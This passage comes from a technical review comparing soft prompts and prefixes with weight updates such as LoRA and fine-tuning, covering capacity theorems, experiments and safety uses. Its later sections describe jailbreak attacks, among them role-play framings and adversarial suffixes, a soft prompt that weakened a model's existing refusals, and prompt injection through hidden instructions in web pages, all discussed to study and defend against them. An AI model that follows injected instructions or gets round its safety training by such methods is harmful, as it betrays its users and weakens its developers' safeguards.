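The last term is the same for every known point, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. The remaining terms form a linear function of x plus a constant. The frozen head's attention score for any prompt vector has the same form, so one can look for a prompt vector that makes the two match. If x has d coordinates, matching the coefficients takes d equations and matching the constant takes one. One more equation sets the value the head reads from the prompt vector to y_i. With random weights and at least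 d + 2 hidden dimensions, these d + 2 linear equations almost surely have a solution. An extra shift in the scores suppresses attention from x to itself.

The prompt contains one vector for each of the n known points. For a Lipschitz function on a two-dimensional surface, the mean squared error falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes a prompt four times as long. In the basic version of the construction, this also doubles the bound on each vector's norm. Wider models can use vectors with smaller norms.

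Hsu and Lai conclude that this kind of universality doesn't require pretraining. But the prompt then has to supply everything about the function, one value at a time, and the random network only averages those values. A short prompt that brings out a skill learned in pretraining works quite differently. The theorem also covers only one attention layer, a single input vector and a numerical output, so it doesn't establish that a prompt can control the text a deep language model produces.

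### How much a prompt can store

The universality theorems allow prompts of any length. Meyer and colleagues instead bound how many input-output pairs a prompt of a certain length can make any given transformer reproduce.

A target is a set of desired responses, one for each of k requests. A prompt reaches the target if every response it produces is within ε of the desired one. We assume that no vector in the prompt is longer than r, and that moving the prompt by a distance d moves the output by at most Ld.

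The argument compares a packing number with a covering number. The packing number is how many targets fit into the space of possible responses if any two must be more than 3ε apart. The covering number is how many patches it takes to cover the space of prompts if all the prompts in a patch must give outputs within ε of each other. No patch can reach two targets, because the targets would then be within 3ε of each other. So if there are more targets than patches, some targets cannot be reached.

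For d-dimensional vectors, a prompt of p vectors needs at most (3Lr/ε)^(dp) patches. If each response has m vectors, there is room for at least (r/3ε)^(dmk) targets. The reachable share of targets is at most the first bound divided by the second.

Suppose that 3Lr/ε is 10⁶ and r/3ε is 10, which makes L about 11,000. Each prompt vector can account for at most six response vectors, so a prompt of 20 vectors can account for at most 120, or 12 responses of ten vectors each. With 13 responses, the reachable share is at most 10^(−10d), which for d = 4,096 is 10^(−40,960). Doubling the prompt's length would raise the limit from 12 responses to 24, so capacity grows at most linearly with length. The limit also depends on the logarithm of L. Bounds on L multiply from one layer to the next, so the limit will usually be much looser for a deep model.

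Counting bits gives a cruder limit that holds for any real model. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 16-bit entries, contains about 1.3 million bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the prompt cannot determine more than about 87,000 arbitrary response tokens. The same calculation gives a limit 51 times as high for the rank-8 LoRA described earlier.

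Wang and colleagues also compare prompts with LoRA for a single layer. Memorizing some sets of n pairs requires at least n prompt vectors of dimension d, or nd trainable numbers, while a LoRA with on the order of nd numbers can memorize any suitable set. The two counts are of the same order, so this doesn't prove that LoRA is more efficient.

All these limits apply to arbitrary responses, where knowing one doesn't help you predict the next. A rule such as "refuse every harmful request" covers any number of requests, but specifying it may take very little information if the frozen model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The limits therefore matter more for teaching a model many new facts than for turning refusals on or off.

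Meyer and colleagues also prove that, beyond some number of pairs, the share of targets that prompts of any length can reach falls exponentially with the number of pairs. Attention computes a weighted average, so if order doesn't matter, duplicating every vector in the context changes nothing, and only the proportions of different vectors matter. Attaching a position to each vector extends the argument to cases where order does matter. All the vectors are shorter than r, and those close enough together are interchangeable, so there are only finitely many distinguishable mixtures, however long the prompt is.

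The paper presents its theorem as the first formal proof of why models get worse at using long contexts. But its formula puts the threshold at roughly (2Lr)^d pairs, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. For BERT's 768 dimensions (d) and vectors of length 30 (r), this exceeds 10^1,300 even if L is only 1. The theorem shows that a ceiling exists, but the ceiling is too high to explain why models struggle with contexts of ordinary length.

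### Do the limits contradict universality?

Wang and colleagues proved a limit that seems to contradict the single-head universality results. For any single-layer transformer that meets certain technical conditions, they construct two requests with desired responses that no prompt, however long, can produce exactly. Both requests end in the same token, so the query at that position is the same, and the prompt pulls the attention output there toward the same point in both cases.

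Suppose that, without a prompt, the head's outputs for the two requests are (0, 0) and (0, 1). We want to move the first to (1, 0) and the second to (−1, 1). If p is to the right of both outputs, the second can't move left, and if p is to their left, the first can't move right. At least one output will miss its target by 1 or more, whatever the prompt's length.

Now suppose we want to move both outputs one step to the right, to (1, 0) and (1, 1). No p does this exactly, because p would have to lie on two parallel lines. But p = (1000, 0.5) with an attention share of 0.001 moves the outputs to (1, 0.0005) and (1, 0.9995), and longer vectors can bring them as close to their targets as we like.

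In experiments on three datasets built from their proof, Wang and colleagues found that lengthening the prompt reduced the error only up to a point. A small LoRA on the feed-forward network brought the error almost to zero. Meyer and colleagues extended the limit to approximate answers and to layers with several heads, provided the feed-forward weights are small and the dimension exceeds h² + 2h, where h is the number of heads. BERT meets the second condition, since it has 768 dimensions and its 12 heads require more than 168.

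The single-head universality results still hold because they concern one-token requests, or functions that treat each token separately. In Wang and colleagues' example, the output at the last token has to depend on an earlier token. Petrov's constructions for functions with this kind of dependence use at least three attention layers. Depth also matters for chat models because chat software typically ends every request with the same marker tokens. In the first layer, these tokens have the same queries for every request, but from the second layer on, their vectors carry information about what the user wrote.

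The table compares the assumptions behind the main theorems.

| Result | Weights | What the prompt must do | Prompt length | Error and vector size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, Petrov and colleagues | Chosen for the task format | Any map from one token to one token | One vector | No error, but needs precise entries |
| Universality, Wang and colleagues | Chosen for a given error | Any Lipschitz function of a sequence, for a given constant | Set in advance | Error set in advance |
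| Universality, Petrov and colleagues | Chosen once | Any continuous function on a sphere | Grows as the error shrinks | Any error, with growing vectors |
| Universality, Hsu and Lai | Random | Any Hölder function of one input | Grows as the error shrinks | Any error, with growing vectors |
| Single-layer limit, Wang and colleagues | Any that meet the conditions | Two specially constructed pairs | Any | Exact match, vectors of any size |
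| Linear bound, Meyer and colleagues | Any | Arbitrary responses to k requests | Fixed | Fixed error, bounded vectors |
| Ceiling, Meyer and colleagues | Any | Arbitrary responses to k requests | Any | Fixed error, bounded vectors |

The last column shows why the ceiling is compatible with universality. Meyer and colleagues fix the error and the maximum vector length, while the single-head constructions use longer vectors to reach smaller errors. Real models normalize vector lengths between layers, which partly prevents this. Petrov lists this normalization among the features the theory leaves out. Still, longer vectors seem to help in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained soft prompts on LLaMA-7B, the prompt's norm kept rising until the training loss leveled off.

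### Finding the prompt for a given model

The single-head constructions build the prompt directly from known values of the target function. In practice, one usually has to search for a prompt by gradient descent, which can fail even when a good one exists. *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* (2024) proves that gradient descent converges for very long prefixes, but only in a simplified model that omits the request's own keys and values. All attention in that model goes to the prefix, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to real transformers, where attention is split between the prefix and the request.

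The theorems also don't determine how easily one can steer a given pretrained model. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a soft prompt of six vectors could not make a pretrained network predict optimally on sequences from a mixture of two coins, and lengthening it to 25 brought only marginal gains. Petrov suggests that prompts mainly change how a model processes individual tokens, while the attention patterns from pretraining move information between them. If so, tasks that need no new attention patterns would be easy to reach. Petrov adds that developers could guarantee token-level flexibility by building a suitable head into every layer.

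The universality results weigh against Petrov and colleagues' earlier argument that prompts may be unable to teach a model new harmful behavior. After proving them, Petrov raised the concern that it may be impossible to ensure that a transformer behaves well under every prompt, but acknowledged that the results require weights that real models may not have. Settling the question for a particular model would require a theorem that derives from its actual weights which functions a prompt can reach. Petrov considers such a theorem much harder to prove and leaves the problem open.

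## Tuned prompts and weight updates compared by experiment

The most direct evidence on trained models comes from tuning a prompt and tuning the weights on the same data. Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the cleanest comparison of this kind in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, the source of the two-coin result mentioned above. It is the cleanest because it uses coin flips, for which one can calculate the best possible predictions exactly.

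### A prompt as evidence

Genewein and colleagues start from the idea that pretraining pushes a network towards Bayesian prediction. If a network trains on sequences from many sources and has to infer each sequence's source from its tokens, it makes the smallest errors on average by predicting like a Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior that reflects how common each source was in training, and updates the sources' probabilities after every token. Its prediction is an average over the sources, weighted by their current probabilities. A large enough network, trained for long enough, comes close to this ideal. On this view, a prompt only supplies evidence and doesn't change the prior or the updating rule.

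A long enough prompt can adapt an ideal predictor to any single source that pretraining covered. For example, suppose the predictor was pretrained on coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, it puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). We can adapt it to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by placing made-up flips before the real ones. One head in eight made-up flips gives a prediction of 2/10, but one more head would raise it to 3/11, or 27%. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the prediction is also about 20%, and another head barely changes it.

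The account predicts that prompting will fail for mixtures of tasks. Suppose each sequence comes from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal probability. After eight heads and six tails, the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the 80% coin, so the chance of another head is about 76%. The pretrained predictor, which starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, would give 9/16, or 56%. No prompt made of coin flips can correct this, because updating a uniform prior on flips always produces a distribution with a single peak, and the mixture has two. For instance, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would favor a fair coin, which the mixture rules out.

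The other predicted failure is on tasks that differ substantially from everything in pretraining. If a source has a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. An unfamiliar coin isn't new in this sense, because the uniform prior includes it. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which tasks would be new to a large language model.

The first prediction has exceptions. If the prior has two separate peaks, balanced evidence can preserve both. A predictor whose prior covers every computable source can imitate any of them given a suitable prompt, though the prompt may need to be very long. The argument also assumes that the prompt is made of ordinary tokens. A soft prompt can put the network into states that no sequence of tokens would produce, so its limits have to be found by experiment.

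### One coin and two coins

Genewein and colleagues pretrained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips from random coins. One was a transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. They adapted both to a target using sequences of 50 flips and tested them on sequences of 200.

Four methods looked for a prefix of six positions:

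- an exhaustive search over all 64 sequences of heads and tails
- weighted blends of heads and tails
- any pair of numbers in place of a token
- an ordinary soft prompt, with 128 numbers per position

Five methods updated weights instead. They changed the input embedding, the output layer, both, all weights, or (in the transformer only) the attention block through a rank-4 LoRA.

For a single 20% coin, the soft prompt was the only prefix method that made both networks predict optimally. Its predictions got only slightly worse on sequences four times as long as those used for tuning. The exhaustive search covered every hard prompt of six flips, so the soft prompt must have done something that six real flips cannot do. Most of the weight updates also worked well.

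For the two-coin mixture, even a soft prompt of 25 vectors fell short of the optimum, and the other prefix methods did worse. Full fine-tuning and LoRA reached the optimum, even on the longer sequences. They used the same data and number of training steps as the soft prompt, so differences in data or training length don't explain its failure. Either no suitable soft prompt exists for that network or gradient descent didn't find it. The Bayesian account makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't prove it for soft prompts.

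The researchers also tuned soft prompts on a transformer with random weights, which has no learned prior for evidence to update. A soft prompt still brought its predictions close to the optimum for both random coins and the two-coin mixture, although a gap remained. The predictions deteriorated quickly after 50 flips, and the same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. A soft prompt can apparently use untrained attention to build a computation, much as in Hsu and Lai's theorem about random transformers, but the result seems fragile.

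### Benchmarks on language models

In 2021, Li and Liang reported that prefixes roughly matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into text, and beat it when examples were scarce. Lester and colleagues' soft prompts caught up with full fine-tuning on the largest models, which had 11 billion parameters. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) puts the remaining difference for large models at a couple of percentage points on most tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. P-Tuning v2, which trains vectors at every layer, did about as well as full fine-tuning on models from 330 million to 10 billion parameters, but sometimes fell short on labeling the words in a sentence, particularly with smaller models.

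Results on newer models are less consistent. Ostermann and colleagues still say that learned inputs do well with little data, but ordinary prefix tuning did badly in the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which used one example per class. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on 27 datasets using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of the methods were soft prompts of 100 vectors, soft prompts of the same length generated by a small network, and prefixes of 32 positions. These generally did worse than the other four, which included LoRA, and some runs gave every question the same answer. The researchers suspect unsuitable training settings.

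How well a model performs before tuning may also matter. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested tuned prompts on π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. On two tasks, the frozen model succeeded 5% of the time. A prompt with 16 vectors for the main model and 16 for the component that generates movements raised this to 23.3% and 31.7%, which matched or beat a comparable LoRA with about 400 times as many parameters. On opening a drawer, which the frozen model already managed 30% of the time, the same kind of prompt lowered the success rate to 21.7%. Stopping training early raised it to 45%, so training reached a good prompt and then moved away from it. Every version of LoRA raised the success rate on this task.

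### Imitating a fine-tuned model

A more direct test is to train a prompt on a fine-tuned model's own outputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did this in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), using pairs of public models. One model in each pair had been trained with reinforcement learning on math, programming or multi-step computer tasks, and the other was the version from just before that training. They collected answers from the trained model, generally kept only the correct ones, and tuned a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the frozen earlier version more likely to produce those answers.

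Their measure, recovery, is the share of the performance gap that the soft prompt closes. It was at least 90% in 22 of 23 settings, and in 15 the prompted model matched or exceeded the model it imitated. For example, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on a set of 500 software bugs from 24.9% to 44.1%, and the soft prompt raised it to 45.7%. The models ranged from 7 to 35 billion parameters, and recovery was above 99% in the four settings with models of at least 27 billion. Three of those four settings involved computer tasks, however, so size may not be the reason.

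Two things inflate these figures. First, some of the gaps are tiny. The highest recovery, 200%, comes from a benchmark with 267 attempts, where reinforcement learning added 7 successes and the prompt added 14. Second, Zhang and colleagues report the stage of training that scored best on the test itself. In one run, recovery peaked at 92.6% and ended at 85.7%, so reporting the best stage instead of the last can add several percentage points.

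A second experiment avoids choosing the best stage. It used a model with 4 billion parameters and a separate expert for each of four subjects, and the researchers kept the final version of each prompt. (They did choose the optimizer and learning rate on the instruction-following test.)

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Expert | Soft prompt | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 55.9% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 97% |
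| Programming | 58.6% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 73% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.4% | 50.4% | 49.2% | 80% |
| Instruction following | 42.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 97% |
| Average | 50.4% | 66.6% | 65.4% | 92% |

The prompts reproduced large gains almost completely and small ones less well.

In a test on math with a 20-billion-parameter model, prompts of 2, 8 and 32 vectors closed 51%, 74% and 90% of the gap. A 256-vector prompt closed 96.1%, and a LoRA with about 10% more parameters, trained on the same answers, closed 95.7%. Changing the weights showed no advantage on this task.

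Models with equal scores can still behave differently, so Zhang and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for each next token on 100 new math questions. They measured the distance between models by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The tuned prompt closed 86.8% of this distance. It made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and words such as "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model questioned its intermediate results more often, as the trained model does. Written instructions telling the model to check its work closed at most 2.1%, although the researchers didn't search for the best wording.

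They also blocked different parts of the text from attending to the prompt. 80% of the improvement remained when only the response could attend to the prompt, and 33% remained when only the question could. The prompt worked mainly by guiding the response as the model wrote it, and less by changing how the model encoded the question.

Reinforcement learning may be unusually easy to imitate because it often draws on skills the model already has. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) offers some support for this. Training only 13 parameters brought a Qwen model to 94.7% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and training a single parameter gave about 82%. Other models need more parameters; a Llama model reached 85% with 500 and barely improved with fewer than five. If a weight update with only a few parameters can produce most of a gain, it's less surprising that a few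 input vectors can too.

The transfer can also go from prompt to weights. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a method that first tunes a soft prompt for a task and then updates the weights so that the model reproduces the prompted behavior without the prompt.

### Reversing chat training

In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) tried to undo fine-tuning with a soft prompt. The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and comes in pretrained and chat versions. Nordby tuned prompts to make the chat version predict ordinary web text as well as the pretrained one does, as measured by loss (lower is better).

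| Version | No prompt | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2.3097 | 2.2916 | 2.2863 | 2.2848 |
| Chat | 2.3342 | 2.3071 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |
| Difference | 0.0245 | 0.0155 | 0.0095 | 0.0087 |

With a 64-vector prompt, the chat version did better than the pretrained version did without one, so the usual formula would put the gap closed at 166%. But the web text came from a different collection than TinyLlama's pretraining data, and prompts also helped the pretrained version adapt to it. Comparing the two versions with prompts of the same length controls for this adaptation. The difference between them shrank from 0.0245 to 0.0087, so the prompt closed about 64% of the gap.

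The percentage is uncertain because the initial difference was so small, and average loss on web text is a poor measure of specific behaviors. In sample outputs, the prompted chat model was still far more likely than the pretrained one to start a dialogue. Nordby points out that the tuning data contained no unusual amount of dialogue, so suppressing that tendency would have done little to reduce the loss.

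### Prefixes that carry knowledge

New facts should be harder to supply than a change in style or method, since the vectors have to hold the information themselves. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes, which they call cartridges, to hold long documents. A user loads a cartridge in place of the document and then asks questions.

A cartridge trained by having the model predict the document's text gave almost perfect recall and used 107 times less memory than keeping the document in context, but the model handled other kinds of questions poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model write questions and answers about passages from the document. They then trained the cartridge so that the model's next-token probabilities matched those it gives with the passage in context. Cartridges trained this way performed as well as the full documents while using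 38.6 times less memory on average.

They also trained LoRAs for the same purpose. One task was to translate from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, using a textbook. When each method used about 0.6 gigabytes, the prefix beat LoRA by 4.5 points on chrF, a measure of overlap with reference translations. At 16 bits per number, that is roughly 300 million trainable numbers each, so the result is weak evidence about prompts or LoRAs of ordinary size. But it does show that a large prefix can enable a frozen model to use a language it hardly knows. Translating Kalamang isn't necessarily a "substantially new" task in the Bayesian sense, because the model could already learn from the textbook when the textbook was in its context.

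Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, gave each document its own cartridge and varied the compression. At 20× compression, for example, a document of 2,000 tokens gets a cartridge of 100 positions. They tested Qwen3-8B without the document, with it, and with its cartridge. From their scores one can calculate how much of the benefit of having the document each cartridge provides:

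| Documents | Score without document | Score with document | Gap closed at 5× | At 20× | At 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 85% | 83% | 80% |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| Research papers | 19.2 | 56.7 | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Financial reports | 2.9 | 66.8 | 86% | 66% | 31% |
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 102% | 101% | 100% |

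The financial questions require exact figures from tables, and the reports average only about 1,000 tokens, so at 100× compression a cartridge has about ten positions. A cartridge for a patient record has more than a hundred at the same compression. The steep decline for financial reports is consistent with the cartridge running out of capacity, in line with the bounds on how many arbitrary responses a prompt can store.

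Combining cartridges can fail even when each works alone. Cartridges trained separately on 20 patients' records gave 73.6% accuracy when only the right one was loaded, but 26.0% when all 20 were loaded, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Training them together, so that each sometimes appeared alongside the others, raised that accuracy to 77.8%. Smaller combinations seem easier. Eyuboglu and colleagues successfully joined two separately trained cartridges. Zhang and colleagues joined their four soft prompts and averaged 67.8%, the same as a single model whose weights they had trained to imitate all four experts.

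### Too little capacity or poor training

When a learned input falls short, one way to find the cause is to train an input of the same size differently. The set of available inputs stays the same, so any improvement must come from a better search. Eyuboglu and colleagues varied the starting point. On the patient records, cartridges that started from random numbers reached 29.9% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for those that started from the keys and values of random tokens and 55.3% for those that started from the beginning of the records. Changing the training target also helped. On the Kalamang task, training on the same generated conversations to match probabilities instead of predicting the next token raised the chrF score from 24.9 to 33.5.

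Poor training probably explains much of the soft prompts' poor performance in *PEFT-Bench* too. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method. Zhang and colleagues used 0.01 for the prompts in their length comparison, 200 times as high, with the same type of optimizer. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but a soft prompt that starts from ordinary embeddings may hardly move at the lower rate.

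Longer prompts can also be harder to train. In Zhang and colleagues' length comparison, recovery fell from 93% with 256 vectors to 88% with 512, even though the longer prompt should have been able to do nearly everything the shorter one could, for example by making its extra vectors attract little attention.

Capacity is the more likely explanation where theory predicts a limit and a weight update succeeds on the same data, as with the two coins or the small transformers that had to count. It is also likely where adding vectors keeps helping. Nordby tuned prompts to make small Pythia language models predict the moves in chess games. The model with 70 million parameters improved until the prompt had about 512 vectors, and one with 160 million was still improving slightly at 1,024. Even then, the larger model had trouble producing legal moves. Nordby suggests that the prompts repurposed parts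 of the models' machinery to get surface features right, such as the format of a move, without uncovering any real ability to play. But Nordby didn't compare the prompts with weight updates, and most runs ended before training had converged, so the study doesn't show whether models this small could have learned chess by fine-tuning.

Nordby also tuned prompts to make a model predict the token eight places further ahead than usual. A tuned prompt of 64 vectors lowered the loss of a 410-million-parameter model from 12.3 to 7.1. The unprompted model was doing worse than chance at this unfamiliar task, since guessing evenly among a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Nordby found no obvious pattern in the outputs and suspects that the prompt merely pushed the model toward common tokens.

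### Outside the training data

Learned inputs have often done better than weight updates on material that differs from the training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam unrelated to the documents. As the LoRAs grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. As prefixes grew over almost the same range of sizes, accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%.

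*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) found an advantage for prefix tuning within a single task. Models were trained in English and tested in other languages on drawing inferences and answering questions about a text. On Llama 3.1 8B, prefix tuning beat a LoRA with a similar number of parameters by up to 4–6%, and the results on Mistral 7B were similar. Lester and colleagues had earlier reported that soft prompts transferred better than full fine-tuning to questions from a different domain.

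Zhang and colleagues tested their four combined prompts on six benchmarks outside the four subjects. The prompts raised the frozen model's average score from 50.3% to 56.6%. Combined LoRAs, trained on the same answers, reached 53.8%, and the model trained to imitate all four experts reached 53.5%. Part of the prompts' advantage over the LoRAs may come from how each set was combined, because the researchers placed the prompts one after another but added the LoRAs together at half strength.

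One possible explanation, from Genewein and colleagues, is that prompts rely on a model's ability to learn from context, which in some studies generalizes more flexibly than fine-tuning does. A simpler explanation is that a prompt changes less than fine-tuning does, although it can still alter answers to unrelated requests while it is in place.

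## Adding safety behavior through learned inputs

Safety behavior is harder to produce with a learned input than math or translation, because the model has to refuse some requests and still answer others that look much like them. Researchers have tried searching for new input vectors for each request and training a fixed set of vectors to use with every request.

### A new search for each request

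*Test-Time Safety Alignment* takes the per-request approach. It adjusts the embeddings X of the user's prompt to minimize h(f(X)), where f(X) is the model's response and h is a harm score. The score is the highest of 13 ratings from OpenAI's Moderation API, a free classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and self-harm, so a response scores low only if it rates low in every category.

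The API returns numbers but no gradients, so the method has to estimate which way to move:

1. Generate a response of 128 tokens and score it. Stop if the score is below 0.1.
2. Make eight copies of X, add different random noise to each, and score the model's response to each copy.
3. Combine the noise into g = (1/8) Σ_i [h(f(X + μU_i)) − h(f(X))] U_i / μ, where U_i is the noise in copy i and μ sets its size. Noise that made the response more harmful gets a positive weight, so g points roughly toward more harm.
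4. Move X a fixed distance in the opposite direction and start again, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers tested five instruction-tuned models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which use role-play and similar framings to get harmful requests around safety training, and on 400 direct harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows how many prompts led to responses that the API flagged as harmful. Steps and times are averages over the WildJailbreak prompts that triggered a search.

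| Model | WildJailbreak, before | After | HarmBench, before | After | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 | 5.7 | 21.1 |

The zeros are less surprising than they seem because the same API guides the search and scores the result. The search continues until the API's score falls below 0.1, so a count of zero means only that every search reached that threshold in time. A provider could reach zero with less computation by withholding every flagged response.

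The small size of the changes is more informative. The adjusted embeddings always decoded back to the original tokens, so the model's response changed even though the text of the prompt did not. The direction of the change also seems to matter little. On Llama 3.1, estimating g from one noisy copy worked about as well as using eight. With one copy, the search can only move forward or backward along a random direction in a space of more than half a million dimensions. If that is enough, safe responses must lie close by in a great many directions. A useful control would make random moves and keep the response with the lowest score, but none of the three baselines does this. The closest, RESTA, adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote without using the API. It left 199 of Llama's responses flagged.

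To check for harm to ordinary use, the researchers ran the method on 210 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The average harm score did not rise for any model. But the score can't distinguish a helpful answer from nonsense or a refusal, which also scores close to zero, so this result can't rule out over-refusal. The search starts only when a response scores 0.1 or more, which is a better safeguard because most harmless requests get the model's usual answer. Each full step requires nine responses and nine API calls.

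The test prompts came from existing collections, so the results don't measure how the method would fare against an attacker who knew about it and could aim for harmful responses that the API scores too low. The researchers also ran the search in reverse, to make responses more harmful, and it failed. They attribute the failure to safety training, but also note that when nearly all responses score close to zero, the differences that guide the search are mostly noise. The failure is therefore weak evidence about attacks that use the model's gradients.

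### Does the search need a safety-trained model?

Gemma, the only model that still produced flagged responses, may have had weaker safety training than the others. It also has the smallest embeddings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers conclude that their method amplifies existing safety training but cannot fully replace it.

In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, the same two researchers (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) had already tried this kind of search on models without safety training. They had pretrained models, including versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, continue open-ended text by 20 tokens. The search made the continuations less toxic, as scored by Perspective, another moderation tool, and usually kept them more fluent than competing methods did at a similar level of toxicity.

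A learned input can therefore make a model's text less offensive even if the model has had no safety training. But pretraining data includes plenty of inoffensive text, so inoffensive continuations were probably already among the model's likely outputs. Refusing a politely worded request for dangerous instructions is a different behavior, which these experiments didn't test.

### One soft prompt for every request

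A fixed soft prompt avoids the computation of searching, but it has to work on requests it wasn't trained on. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) first studied why written safety instructions work. They gave eight chat models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with matching verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials, and examined the last layer's vector at the end of each question. The harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without instructions. Adding instructions moved both groups in a direction associated with refusal but didn't separate them further.

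This suggests that the models could recognize harmful requests but didn't always act on the distinction. Zheng and colleagues' method, directed representation optimization (DRO), trains a soft prompt to make the models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt and fits a function r(x) that estimates from the final vector x how likely the model is to refuse. Training raises r(x) for harmful questions and lowers it for harmless ones, relative to its value with the written prompt. A penalty discourages other changes to x. Without it, the models' average win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 63.5% to 52.6%.

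The table shows how often the eight models complied with harmful requests from two collections that Zheng and colleagues did not use for training. A safety classifier judged the responses. Ordinary prompt tuning used the same 200 questions as DRO but trained the vectors to reproduce example responses.

| Requests | No prompt | Written prompt | Ordinary prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
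| AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| AdvBench with adversarial suffixes | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

DRO also reduced false refusals. The models refused 7.1% of a separate set of harmless questions with the written prompt and 2.0% with the DRO prompt. For Llama-2-chat, which had extensive safety training, the written prompt raised false refusals from 1% to 19%, and DRO lowered them to 5%. General helpfulness was about the same with DRO as with the written prompt (63.5% and 62.5%), but fell to 56.3% with ordinary prompt tuning.

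The suffix test is weak because Zheng and colleagues optimized the suffixes against Llama-2-chat and reused them on all eight models, without adapting them to the soft prompt. Even so, ordinary prompt tuning raised Llama-2-chat's compliance under this attack from 2% to 27%. A soft prompt trained for safety can evidently weaken protection the model already has.

Six of the eight models had not had extensive safety training, according to their documentation. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, complied with 86% of the AdvBench requests without a prompt, 62% with the written prompt and 6% with the vectors learned by DRO. The model already refused some requests and could distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, so DRO strengthened a weak existing behavior. Zheng and colleagues left out models without chat training because such models are poor at both helping and refusing.

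Other designs adapt the vectors to each request without running a search. *Sysformer* (2025) trains a module that rewrites the embeddings of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to suit each user request. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) uses the model's early layers to process the request and a small network to generate defensive vectors, which it inserts at later layers. Both keep the model's weights frozen, but the second needs access to the model's internal layers, which goes beyond what a soft prompt can do.

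### Copying a safer model

Another approach is to train a soft prompt on the outputs of a safer model. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose this as a way for developers to fix safety problems between major releases. Their "patch" consists of 50 vectors, or about 0.003% as many numbers as Llama-2-7B has parameters. Training has two stages:

- The patch first learns to make the frozen model reproduce the safer model's responses.
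- It then learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the safer model's response more likely and the original model's response less likely. A filter keeps only pairs with a clear difference in safety.

The first stage alone improved safety only slightly, and the second alone made the text less fluent.

Arif and colleagues tested patches for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests on several families of models. They report that the patches came close to the safer models and matched the safety gains of LoRA with about 1/200 as many parameters. A plain written instruction had little effect on toxicity and bias.

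Of these experiments, this one comes closest to reproducing safety training with an input, because it explicitly uses a safer model as its target. But reducing toxic language and reducing gendered language are narrow goals, and the safer models in those tests were trained specifically for them. A stricter test would compare a pretrained model with its own safety-trained version on harmful and harmless requests, with and without the soft prompt.

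### Five vectors against prompt injection

The most detailed comparison with weight updates concerns a different safety behavior, resistance to prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page. The model should follow the user's instruction and treat the hidden one only as text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five vectors to be placed before the whole input. Half of the training examples contained an injection. For every example, the target was the undefended model's response to the version without an injection, which helps preserve the model's usual style.

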